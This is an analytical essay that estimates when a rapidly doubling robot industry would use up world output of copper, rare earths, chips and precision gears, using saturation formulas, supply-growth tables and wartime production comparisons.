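# When a fast-growing robot sector would use up world output of chips, rare earths, copper and precision parts

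## Robots that build robots, and the parts and metals they need

An industrial explosion is accelerating growth in physical production that would begin once robots and automated factories can build more robots and factories. The number of human workers now limits how much an economy can make, because extra machines are of little use without people to run them. Robots that could do all of that work would remove the limit. Each year's output would include new robots, which would raise the next year's output.

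Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) sketches a path from human labourers directed by AI, to factories run by robots alone, and finally to very small machines that could copy themselves in days or weeks. The middle stage depends on ordinary parts and metals. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy using present American production methods could double its output roughly every year. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do.) World copper output, by contrast, grows by a percent or two a year. If robot production keeps doubling and the output of the parts and metals it uses does not, robots will eventually need all of that output.

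Forethought's researchers expect an array of machines, spread over many factories, that can reproduce only as a group, rather than a single robot that builds a copy of itself. Using robots to make robots is not new. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that in 1980 the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where industrial robots would make other industrial robots. It would have a staff of 100 supervisors and produce about $70 million of output in its first year. But such a plant can make robots only as fast as its suppliers deliver the parts.

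### Why the first automated factories would buy their parts

Engineers who study self-copying machines call a system's ability to meet its own needs "closure". A factory with full closure makes all its own parts and the tools that make them. Freitas and Zachary worked out what this would demand of a factory on the Moon, in a project that grew out of a 1980 NASA summer study. They first tested whether the list of things the factory must make ever ends. A gear needs a gear-cutting machine, the machine needs bearings, and the bearings need a grinder. If making each part adds, on average, less than one new part to the list, the list ends and the factory can in principle copy itself. Otherwise the list never ends. The world economy as a whole passes the test, since it makes all its own machines, but nobody knew how small a piece of it could also pass.

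Supplying the last few percent of a factory's own materials can take more processing than supplying all the rest. In Freitas and Zachary's calculation, a lunar factory could supply more than 90 percent of its own materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. To supply everything, a factory designed around only 18 chemical elements had to process 45 kilograms, and one with the 84-element mix of American industry had to process 2,984. It could therefore make sense to import the remainder, which engineers called "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make. The case for buying in these parts is stronger for a factory on Earth, because its suppliers are a lorry ride away rather than 380,000 kilometres.

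*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) also describes the order of work the NASA team had in mind. Robot arms would first assemble copies of themselves from finished units such as circuit cards and limb sections, and later from chips, motors, bearings, shafts and gears. They would build the machines that make those parts only at the end. An expanding robot industry on Earth would probably follow much the same order, because the parts are already on sale and the plants that make them are slow and costly to copy.

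Chips are the clearest case. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated when AI and robots could keep themselves going without people. Lee, a journalist, imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that restarting the plants would take decades, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, answered that firms would by then have trained AI systems on that knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. She thinks complete self-sufficiency within ten years is more likely than not, while Lee gives it less than a one in ten chance within twenty. In a separate essay, Cotra lists what it could involve, from mines for high-purity quartz to silicon wafers, lithography machines and power plants. Even on Cotra's timetable,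 robots could multiply for several years while people still run much of the chip industry.

Binder makes the best case against worrying about inputs. A sector that has automated everything, including mining, smelting and chipmaking, needs nothing from outside, and since mining is only about 1 percent of output, even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. This seems right for a mature robot economy, and it means that a shortage of parts would not limit growth permanently. But Binder also expects that early in the build-out, investors will outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers and the prices of physical goods will rise, and during that period the world's existing output of parts and metals matters a great deal.

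### What is inside a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot is a mobile machine, shaped roughly like a person, built to work in places that suit people. It can have more than 40 separately driven axes, while a conventional industrial robot has up to seven, according to *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3. Each driven axis needs an actuator, the unit that moves the joint. Most of the inputs that might run short are in the actuators. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators at 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a robot's parts, which now total roughly $30,000 to $150,000.

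In a typical actuator, current flows through copper coils and turns a rotor that carries permanent magnets. These are usually neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets, which produce a strong field for their size. Alden's *The robot boom has a magnet problem* explains that the "light" rare earths neodymium and praseodymium give such a magnet its strength, and small amounts of the "heavy" rare earths dysprosium or terbium let it withstand heat.

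A small motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque. Most designs therefore connect it to the joint through a reducer, a precision gearbox that lowers speed and raises torque. In a strain wave reducer, an oval cam presses a flexible toothed ring into a rigid one. This type is compact and very exact, which suits wrists and elbows. A planetary reducer has several small gears that circle a central one and share the load. It is sturdier and more efficient, and is common in shoulders and hips. Cycloidal reducers, in which an off-centre drive rolls a lobed disc around a ring, withstand shocks well and are used in hips, knees and ankles. Some joints need a straight push instead of a turn, so they use a screw to convert the motor's rotation into linear movement. For heavy loads this can be a planetary roller screw, which has threaded rollers between the shaft and the nut. A position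 encoder at the joint measures how far it has moved.

The rest of the body includes cameras and depth sensors, an inertial sensor for balance, force and touch sensors in the hands and feet, and a frame, usually of aluminium or steel. A lithium-ion battery runs the robot for two to four hours, and copper wiring carries the power. A main computer with a graphics processor or other AI chip handles perception, and smaller controllers run the joints.

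Robot designs still differ a good deal, and so do actuator counts. McKinsey gives Tesla's Optimus 28 actuators in the body and another 50 in its newest hands. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, gives roughly 50 for each hand.

Almost none of these parts come from an industry that mainly serves humanoids. The firms in the table are examples that Bezold and colleagues or McKinsey name.

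| Part | Who makes it | Who else buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Electric-motor firms such as Nidec, Maxon and Kollmorgen | Makers of electric cars, factory equipment and consumer electronics |
| Magnets | Rare-earth refiners and magnet plants, mostly in China | Electric-car makers above all |
| Reducers | Precision-gear firms such as Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco, Leaderdrive and Wittenstein | Makers of industrial robots and precision machinery |
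| Screws | SKF and a few Asian specialists for roller screws; a broader industry for ball screws | Machine-tool and automation firms |
| Force sensors | Small specialists such as ATI Industrial Automation and OnRobot | Other robot makers |
| Cameras and lidar | Electronics firms and car suppliers | Makers of phones and cars |
| Battery cells | CATL, LG Energy Solution, Panasonic, Samsung SDI | Electric-car makers |
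| Computer | Chip companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, and the plants that manufacture for them | Data centres, makers of phones and cars |
| Wiring and coils | Copper mines, smelters and wire makers | Power grids, builders, nearly every manufacturer |

Robots and electric cars have overlapping supply chains for motors, magnets, bearings and power electronics, and McKinsey expects robot makers to benefit from the factories and experience already there. Robot makers can draw much less on the car industry for roller screws and force sensors. Bezold and colleagues add that making more roller screws depends on high-precision grinding machines, which are hard to get. The parts that the car industry buys in huge numbers are plentiful, but robot makers will have to share the supply with car makers.

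Comparing robot demand with world output also assumes that trade stays open, so it can mislead about what any one country could buy. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of capacity at 90 percent for permanent magnets, 40 percent for precision bearings and for position sensors, and 30 percent for the circuit boards that drive the motors.

### Why the humanoid is the unit of account

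Most robots at work today are not humanoids. *Global robot demand in factories 'doubles over 10 years'* (Francis, 2025) cites industry figures showing that factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, while Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Humanoids probably would not dominate a self-expanding industry either. Binder expects its workforce to be mostly robotic arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. In the debate with Cotra, Lee pointed out that for most tasks there is already a simpler, cheaper and more durable robot that can do 90 percent of the job if a person sets the box of parts beside it. Forethought's researchers think many early machines may be humanoids, because most equipment today suits human operators, and that more efficient shapes would follow.

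The humanoid is still a convenient unit. It contains nearly every input that might run short, analysts have published counts of its parts, and its production is starting from almost nothing, so the effect of repeated doubling is easy to follow. Other machines can be expressed roughly as a number of humanoids. Counting driven joints, a seven-axis industrial robot is about a sixth of a forty-axis humanoid. The industrial robots of 2024 contained up to 3.8 million driven joints, against some 640,000 in the humanoids of 2025. The ratio depends on the input, however. A self-driving excavator contains far more steel and copper than a humanoid, but few if any strain wave gears. A figure such as ten million humanoids a year is therefore best read as a quantity of motors, gears, chips and metal, which manufacturers could also use to build other machines.

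### Flows and stocks

Yearly output is a flow, while the robots in use at a given moment and the ore in the ground are stocks. Forecasts of the robot boom are easy to confuse because some give flows and others give stocks. Goldman Sachs's most cautious scenario, as Alden reports it, has a flow of 700,000 humanoids a year in 2035. Citigroup's long-term scenario, which Bezold and colleagues cite, has a stock of up to 648 million humanoids by 2050.

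S&P Global reports an estimate that 10 billion humanoids in operation by 2040, a very aggressive scenario, would require another 16.5 million tonnes of copper. That is the total for the whole robot population. Spread evenly over 14 years, it comes to about 1.2 million tonnes a year. World production in 2025 was about 22.9 million tonnes, according to GlobalData's *Global Copper Mining Market Analysis*, so the robots would need about 5 percent of that output each year. Mistaking the total for a yearly need would put the share at almost three quarters.

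When production keeps doubling, though, about half of all the robots ever built come from the latest doubling period. If production doubled every year until the population reached 10 billion, about 8 million tonnes of that copper would go into robots in the final year alone, more than a third of present world output.

The timing of a mineral shortage likewise depends on yearly world production rather than on reserves or resources. *Mineral commodity summaries 2026* (2026), the US Geological Survey's annual reference, lists the three separately. Brazil has the world's second-largest reserves of rare earths, but its Serra Verde mine, which Alden calls the only significant source of heavy rare earths outside Asia, aims to produce just 6,400 tonnes of mixed rare-earth oxides a year by the end of 2027. Robot makers would be limited by the yearly capacity to mine, separate and refine ore, because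 motor makers can't use it until that is done.

That capacity tends to grow slowly. GlobalData reports that copper production rose by 0.8 percent in 2025 and forecasts growth of 2.3 percent for 2026. Even at the higher rate, copper production would take about thirty years to double, whereas robot production that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in ten years. Output of some other inputs can grow faster than copper. Denain and Rivière regard a fourfold increase in reducer output by 2030 as a reasonable minimum. But no supplier of parts or metals can keep up for long with demand that doubles every few months, or even every year or two, unless its own output starts to double as well. Each input therefore has a saturation date, when robot demand would equal all of world output.

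## How the date is calculated

Four numbers determine the saturation date of an input whose world output stays constant: how many robots manufacturers build in a year, how quickly that number doubles, how much of the input each robot contains, and how much of the input the world produces.

### When supply stays constant

The saturation output is the number of robots a year that the world's whole supply of a material would support. It equals the material's annual world output divided by the amount in each robot (the input intensity). For example, if each robot contained 1 kilogram of a hypothetical material and the world produced 16,384 tonnes of it a year, the saturation output would be 16,384,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière use the same method for robot parts and call the result a ceiling.

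The headroom is saturation output divided by present yearly production. Denain and Rivière estimate that 16,000 humanoids were produced in 2025, which gives the invented material a headroom of 1,024. Robots used 16 tonnes of it that year, about 0.1% of the supply.

Each doubling of robot production halves the headroom. When manufacturers build 32,000 robots a year it is 512, and when they build 64,000 it is 256. After ten doublings it is 1, and robots need every kilogram that the world produces. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the headroom, written log₂. The log₂ of 1,024 is 10 because ten twos multiplied together make 1,024. Multiplying the number of doublings by the length of each one gives the result:

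time to saturation = doubling time × log₂(headroom)

If manufacturers now build P robots a year, each robot contains an amount a of an input, and production doubles every T years, then robots need a × P × 2^(t/T) of that input in year t. This equals world output S when t = T × log₂(S / (aP)).

For the invented material, the natural starting point is the middle of 2025, because 16,000 is the total for that calendar year. Saturation then comes after 2.5 years (about the end of 2027) if robot production doubles every 3 months, and after 5 years (mid-2030) if it doubles every 6 months. It comes after 10 years (mid-2035) for a doubling time of 12 months and after 20 years (mid-2045) for one of 24 months.

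However, the fastest case should not be read as a forecast. Doubling every 3 months from mid-2025 would have brought production to about a million robots a year by the end of 2026, a rate S&P Global says Tesla hopes to reach eventually. For the shorter doubling times, it makes more sense to count from the start of very fast growth than from mid-2025. If that growth starts only once manufacturers already build 128,000 humanoids a year, seven of the ten doublings remain.

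The formula also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time. Forethought expects doubling times to shorten, eventually to days or weeks. In that case, the number of doublings stays the same, and the time to saturation is the sum of the lengths of the individual doublings.

### Which errors move the date most

The time to saturation is proportional to the doubling time, so if the true doubling time is 20 percent longer than the estimate, saturation takes 20 percent longer. Intensity, starting production and supply enter only through the logarithm, so even fairly large errors in them matter much less. An error of a given factor in any of these three shifts the date by the same amount. Higher intensity or starting production makes the date earlier, and higher supply makes it later.

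| Error in intensity, starting production or supply | Doublings | Shift at 3 months | Shift at 6 months | Shift at 12 months | Shift at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent too low | 0.4 | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| Wrong by a factor of 2 | 1 | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Wrong by a factor of 10 | 3.3 | 10 months | 20 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
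| Wrong by a factor of 100 | 6.6 | 20 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

For the invented material, lengthening the doubling time from 12 to 24 months delays saturation by ten years. With a 12-month doubling time, world output of the material would have to be about a thousand times larger to cause the same delay. An error in the doubling time therefore shifts the date much more than a proportional error in the kilograms of material per robot, so a rough figure for the kilograms is good enough for many purposes.

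Errors can compound. If an analyst sets intensity three times too high and supply three times too low, the combined error is ninefold. Errors also matter more when headroom is small. A tenfold error, or 3.3 doublings, is a third of the wait when the headroom is 1,024 (ten doublings) but two thirds of it when the headroom is 32 (five doublings). An input with a headroom below 10 could already be saturated if one number is off by a factor of ten.

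The figure for starting production also depends on which robots are counted. The industrial robots of 2024 and the humanoids of 2025 together contained up to seven times as many driven joints as the humanoids alone. For a part that goes into every joint, saturation would come up to 2.8 doublings earlier if the calculation started from the combined figure and production of both kinds grew at the same rate. Production of industrial robots has so far grown far more slowly than that of humanoids, so 2.8 doublings is an upper limit.

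### When supply grows

World output of most inputs is increasing, which delays the date. Supply has a doubling time too, which in years is about 70 divided by the percentage growth per year (Bartlett, 1978, *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*). At 3 percent growth, supply doubles in about 23 years.

Saturation now depends on how quickly the robots' share of supply doubles. One divided by a doubling time is the number of doublings in a year. If robot production goes through one doubling a year and supply goes through a twenty-third of a doubling, the share goes through the difference, about 0.96 of a doubling. The formula becomes:

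time to saturation = log₂(headroom) ÷ (1/robot doubling time − 1/supply doubling time)

If supply grows 3 percent a year and robot production doubles every year, the hypothetical material reaches saturation after 10.4 years instead of 10. It never reaches saturation if supply doubles at least as fast as robot production, because the robots' share then stays constant or shrinks.

Past growth in metal production gives an idea of what growth is realistic. *Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment* (Kavlak, McNerney and colleagues, 2015) examines whether metal producers could keep up with a boom in solar panels. It measures the growth in yearly world output of 32 metals over every 18-year stretch from 1972 to 2012. The median rate was 2.3 percent a year. Only one stretch in twenty was above 9 percent, and the fastest was 14.7 percent. The table applies these rates to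 the invented material and adds a supply that doubles every two years.

| Supply growth per year | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2.3 percent (median metal) | 2.5 years | 5.1 years | 10.3 years | 21.4 years |
| 9 percent (95th percentile) | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 11.4 years | 26.6 years |
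| 14.7 percent (fastest on record) | 2.6 years | 5.5 years | 12.5 years | 33.1 years |
| 41 percent (doubling every 2 years) | 2.9 years | 6.7 years | 20 years | Never |

If robot production doubles every 3 months, even record growth in supply delays the date by less than two months, compared with thirteen years if production doubles every 24 months. Supply forecasts are therefore worth a lot of effort only if robot production grows fairly slowly.

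Current growth forecasts for copper are near the bottom of the range. JM Financial Services' *Market Speaks* (2026) reports that the International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, expects mine output to grow by 1.6 percent in 2026 and 2.3 percent in 2027. In October 2025 the group had expected 2.3 percent for 2026. If robot production doubles every year, that 0.7-point cut would make copper's saturation date less than four days earlier. Demand for the four main magnet rare earths has doubled since 2015, according to the International Energy Agency's briefing *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. If supply kept pace, it grew by roughly 7 percent a year, faster than the forecasts for copper.

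The historical rates are not a physical limit. Kavlak and colleagues treat 9 percent as the upper end of business as usual, but in an industrial explosion prices might be very high, and robots could help to build the mines. The rates also don't apply to factory-made parts such as gears, whose makers don't have to find and open an ore body. Still, if the robot sector doubled every year, postponing saturation from 10 years to 20 would require producers to sustain growth of 41 percent a year, almost three times the fastest rate that any of the 32 metals achieved.

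The solar study also shows why headroom matters. In one scenario, solar panels supply about 8 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. If all the panels were cadmium telluride, tellurium output would have to grow by 23 percent a year from 2012, from 500 tonnes to more than 20,000. If they were all silicon, silicon output would have to grow by only 2.5 percent a year. The rates differ because panels already used about 40 percent of the world's tellurium but only a tiny fraction of its silicon.

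### Before robots need everything

Robots would disturb the market for an input well before they needed all of it, so two earlier thresholds are useful. The first is when robot demand starts growing by more tonnes per year than supply, so that robots take all the growth. The second is when robots need half of supply.

The share at which robots take all the growth follows from two products. The yearly increase in robot demand is the robots' growth rate times their demand, and the yearly increase in supply is the supply growth rate times total supply. The two increases are equal when:

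robots' share of supply = supply growth rate ÷ robot growth rate

These are continuous growth rates, which measure growth at a single moment. Doubling every year is a continuous rate of 69 percent, and growing 3 percent a year is a continuous rate of just under 3 percent. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a robot share of about 4 percent, as does dividing the robots' doubling time by the supply's doubling time. The robots' share then has to double about 4.5 more times to reach 100 percent, which takes a little under five years.

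For the invented material with 3 percent supply growth, the thresholds fall as follows.

| | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at which robots take all the growth | 1.1 percent | 2.1 percent | 4.3 percent | 8.5 percent |
| Robots take all the growth | 0.9 years | 2.3 years | 5.7 years | 14.1 years |
| Robots need half of supply | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 9.4 years | 19.7 years |
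| Robots need all of supply | 2.5 years | 5.1 years | 10.4 years | 21.9 years |

Other buyers can get a little more of the material each year until robots take all the growth in supply. After that, the amount left for other buyers falls. If the robot sector doubles every year, this amount peaks after 5.7 years at 13 percent above its starting level. Less than four years later, when robots need half of supply, it is about a third below its starting level, and after one more year it is zero.

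Prices would probably start to rise even earlier, since other buyers usually want more each year too. Kavlak and colleagues allow for this by adding the expected growth of all non-solar uses to the demand from solar panels. Where growth in non-robot uses would have absorbed the whole increase in supply, almost any boom in robots would leave some buyers with less than they want. A robot share of 4 percent is therefore best understood as the point at which other users' total consumption has to fall, unless producers expand faster than before.

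The half-of-supply threshold matters because robot makers are then buying as much as all other customers combined. If supply is fixed, they reach it exactly one doubling before they would use the entire supply. Denain and Rivière point out that the actual limits on robot production are lower than the ones they calculate, because the other markets for these parts won't disappear. How much lower depends on what those customers will pay. If robot makers could never obtain more than half of an input, they would reach their limit one doubling earlier than calculated, or 3.3 doublings earlier if they could never obtain more than a tenth.

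### What counts as world output

Several different quantities are called a material's world output, so the supply figure is ambiguous even though geological surveys publish it every year.

World copper output can be measured as mine production or refinery production. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, a chapter of the US Geological Survey's annual reference, puts the 2025 totals at 23 million tonnes mined and 29 million refined. Refined output can exceed mined output because refineries also process scrap. Robot makers buy refined metal, so refinery production is closer to what they could obtain in a given year, though mine production better indicates how much new metal enters the economy. Using the refined figure instead of the mined one delays saturation by only a third of a doubling, or four months if robot production doubles every year.

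The choice matters more for rare earths. Johnston's chapter *Rare Earths* estimates that miners produced 390,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in 2025. That total includes a lot of cerium and lanthanum, which are of little use in strong magnets. Prices reflect the difference, with cerium oxide averaging $1.71 per kilogram in 2025 and mixed neodymium-praseodymium oxide averaging $69. Dividing the full 390,000 tonnes by the amount of magnet metals in a robot would overstate the room for growth. If only a quarter of the tonnage were suitable, the true date would be two doubling times earlier than the calculated one.

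The total may also be too low, because China's 270,000 tonnes is the government's production quota and leaves out undocumented mining. But even if China mined twice its quota, world output would be 69 percent higher and the date would be only three quarters of a doubling time later.

Purity raises a similar problem. Statistics for by-product metals, such as tellurium, generally cover refined material, while those for silicon include grades too impure for solar cells. Kavlak and colleagues therefore repeated their silicon calculation using only metallurgical-grade silicon, the purer form from which manufacturers make nearly all solar cells. They still found that silicon panels could supply all the world's electricity without silicon production growing faster than metal production had in the past. The equivalent check for robots is to count only the gears, chips or magnets that a robot maker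 could install.

The date depends most on whether the calculation counts supply that a particular buyer cannot get. The IEA reports that in 2024 China produced 60 percent of the world's mined magnet rare earths, 91 percent of the refined output and 94 percent of sintered permanent magnets, which are made by pressing and heating metal powder. A robot maker without access to Chinese supplies would be left with 6 percent of world magnet output. The same robot demand would use up that 6 percent about four doublings sooner than it would use up total world output.

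But a fair calculation has to reduce demand as well as supply. If only buyers outside China lose access, only the robots built outside China draw on the remaining 6 percent. If those robots are a fifth of the world total, saturation outside China would come about 1.7 doublings sooner than for the world as a whole, instead of four. Chinese robot makers would meanwhile have more magnets than before.

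This kind of supply can also change suddenly. After China introduced export controls on seven heavy rare earths and related magnets in April 2025, exports fell sharply, and some carmakers cut production or briefly closed plants until licences arrived. China announced much wider controls that October and suspended them a month later. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027.

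### Ten billion robots by 2040

Elon Musk has predicted that 10 billion humanoid robots will exist by 2040. In *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*, Adamas Intelligence, a firm that researches rare-earth and battery-metal markets, calculates the material and production this would require. At about 60 kilograms each, the robots would contain 600 million tonnes of material. The calculation assumes that manufacturers build 5 million robots a year by 2030, with 10 million in use by then. To reach 10 billion, production would have to grow by 99 percent a year, nearly doubling annually, and would approach 5 billion robots a year in 2040.

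About half of the 600 million tonnes would therefore go into robots built in 2040. The final year accounts for 94 percent of all robots ever built if production doubles every 3 months, 75 percent at 6 months, 50 percent at 12 months and 29 percent at 24 months. The faster production grows, the more an average over the whole period understates the peak.

Adamas Intelligence gives the total for the whole robot population and how much yearly output would have to grow by 2040 to supply robots alone. The last column of the table applies the fixed-supply formula to these figures.

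| Input | Total for 10 billion robots, in years of current world output | Robot demand in 2040, as a multiple of current yearly output | Years after 2030 until saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NdFeB magnets | 186 | 93 | 3.5 |
| Lithium | 14 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Graphite | 13 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Cobalt | 8 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Nickel | 4 | 2 | 9.0 |
| Copper | 4 | 2 | 9.0 |

On this growth path, robots would need as many NdFeB magnets as the world now makes by about the end of 2033, when manufacturers would be building about 54 million robots a year. Robots' demand for copper would not reach current world output until about the middle of 2039. The totals and yearly multiples don't show when a shortage would occur. The expansion needed for magnets is 46 times as large as for copper, but the two dates are only five and a half years apart.

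Robots would not have used very much material in total by these dates. Bartlett's formula for cumulative consumption implies that, if robot production doubles every year, all the robots built by saturation contain about 1.4 years' worth of world output. Copper reserves, by comparison, amount to more than 40 years of mine production.

Adamas Intelligence considers the scenario unrealistic and expects humanoid production to reach less than 1 percent of the level in the calculation. The firm presents the figures to show how hard Musk's target would be to meet. They are more useful as a test of the method than as a forecast.

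In February 2026 Ryan Castilloux, the firm's managing director, told S&P Global that 10 billion robots could consume about 92 million tonnes of copper, four times current annual world production. The same article also gives an estimate of 16.5 million tonnes. The two estimates imply roughly 9 kilograms and 1.65 kilograms of copper per robot. This more than fivefold difference moves copper's saturation date by about two and a half years if the robot sector doubles every year, and by a little over seven months if it doubles every 3 months.

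## How quickly a robot sector could double

The doubling time affects the saturation date more than any other number in the formula. It is also the hardest to estimate, because robot production has a short history and nobody has yet seen robots build most new robots. The evidence comes from recent production counts, wartime factories and models of automated economies.

### Production in 2025 and 2026

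Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type manufacturers built in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

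If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière doubt that this trend will last. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity rather than for work. They trust the quadruped trend more, because quadrupeds already do paid inspection and security work. They still give the humanoid trend some weight, because manufacturers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines for humanoids, and growth could continue if the robots become useful.

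DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that the market-research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, as many as in the whole of 2025, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. TMTPost's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026) reported that in August the firm had forecast more than 50,000 for the year, or 210 percent growth. That forecast implies a 2025 total of about 16,000, which agrees with Denain and Rivière's estimate. At 54,000, humanoid production would have doubled about 1.7 times since the 2025 baseline, or once every seven months or so.

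Other organisations' counts for the first half of 2026 vary by more than a factor of two.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | more than 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | more than 30,000, Chinese makers only |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | more than 40,000, from China only |

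*Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the first and fourth figures, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the highest. The highest figure is about twice the lowest. Counterpoint's count is the most useful because its 2025 total matches the baseline. Dividing one organisation's 2026 figure by another's 2025 figure could easily make a difference in definitions look like growth.

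Growth also appears to be slowing a little in Counterpoint's numbers. Shipments in the first half were nearly four times those of a year earlier, a doubling every six months. If the fourth quarter matches the third, shipments in the second half will be about three times those of a year earlier, a doubling every seven and a half months.

Starting from mid-2025, yearly doubling gives only 32,000 humanoids in 2026, and six-month doubling gives 64,000. Starting instead from actual 2026 production would bring saturation forward by about eight months for a doubling time of 12 months and by almost two and a half years for a doubling time of 24 months. It would delay saturation by about two months for a doubling time of 6 months and by seven months for a doubling time of 3 months.

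Denain and Rivière's doubt about who buys humanoids still seems right for most of the market. Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that entertainment, research, education and data collection took more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. Another 19 percent were used as guides and shop assistants. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. But both shares were rising, and the Chinese maker UBTech raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000.

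### When demand suddenly jumps

If robots could do most manual jobs, demand for them would be far larger than anything in these trends. Denain and Rivière therefore compared annual output growth before and after the shock in industries that had to expand suddenly. The last column of the table gives the doubling times implied by their growth figures.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
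|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Camera-guided drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

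In the shocks that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped production now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so the same change would raise its growth to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold a year. They conclude that after such a shock, quadruped production could double every 5 to 8 months, and production of arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months.

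None of these industries came close to doubling every three months, or 16-fold growth a year. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, and it still took four years to become a large industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. Robot production could grow faster than these industries did, since robots that replace manual workers would be worth far more than tanks or rubber, but it could also grow more slowly, because wartime governments can order whole industries to change what they make.

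Denain and Rivière also considered a scenario in which the shock arrives at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are building 200,000 humanoids a year. At historical growth rates, production would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, doubling every five to six and a half months. After allowing for factory construction and scarce parts, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable (doubling every 9 to 12 months) and 5 to 10 million plausible (doubling every six to eight months). These lower figures are better forecasts of production, but we shouldn't use them to estimate when parts would run short, because they already allow for a shortage.

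Construction time matters most when production doubles quickly. A new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant could take 6 to 10 months. If every factory takes nine months and production doubles every year, the plants under construction must have about 70 percent of the capacity of those already running. If production doubles every three months instead, they must have seven times the capacity of those running, and firms would have to commit money for three future doublings before selling the robots from the first.

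The number of workers is a smaller problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

### Converting the car industry

During the Second World War, many car companies switched their factories to making planes and tanks. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates how many robots car factories could make if they were converted. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each comes to 135 million tonnes. At about 80 kilograms per robot, the same tonnage would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes that half of this capacity would survive the conversion, and estimates that output could reach roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Growing that fast from 2026 production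 would require output to double about every four months.

The estimate treats a kilogram of robot as no harder to make than two kilograms of car. But a humanoid's joints need dozens of small motors and precision gearboxes, and car factories can't simply switch to making those. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world now makes only enough of these gearboxes for about half a million humanoids a year. Todd acknowledges that another input, such as a type of sensor, could become the bottleneck. The calculation also assumes that every car factory in the world switches to robots, which would leave none making cars. It is best understood as an estimate of how much assembly space and ordinary metalworking capacity robot makers could take over.

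Without the car factories, Todd expects the expansion to take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years if production doubles every year, as Tesla's car production often did. Todd guesses that advanced AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past expansions, partly because the first robots could work day and night building more factories.

### How fast robots and factories could copy themselves

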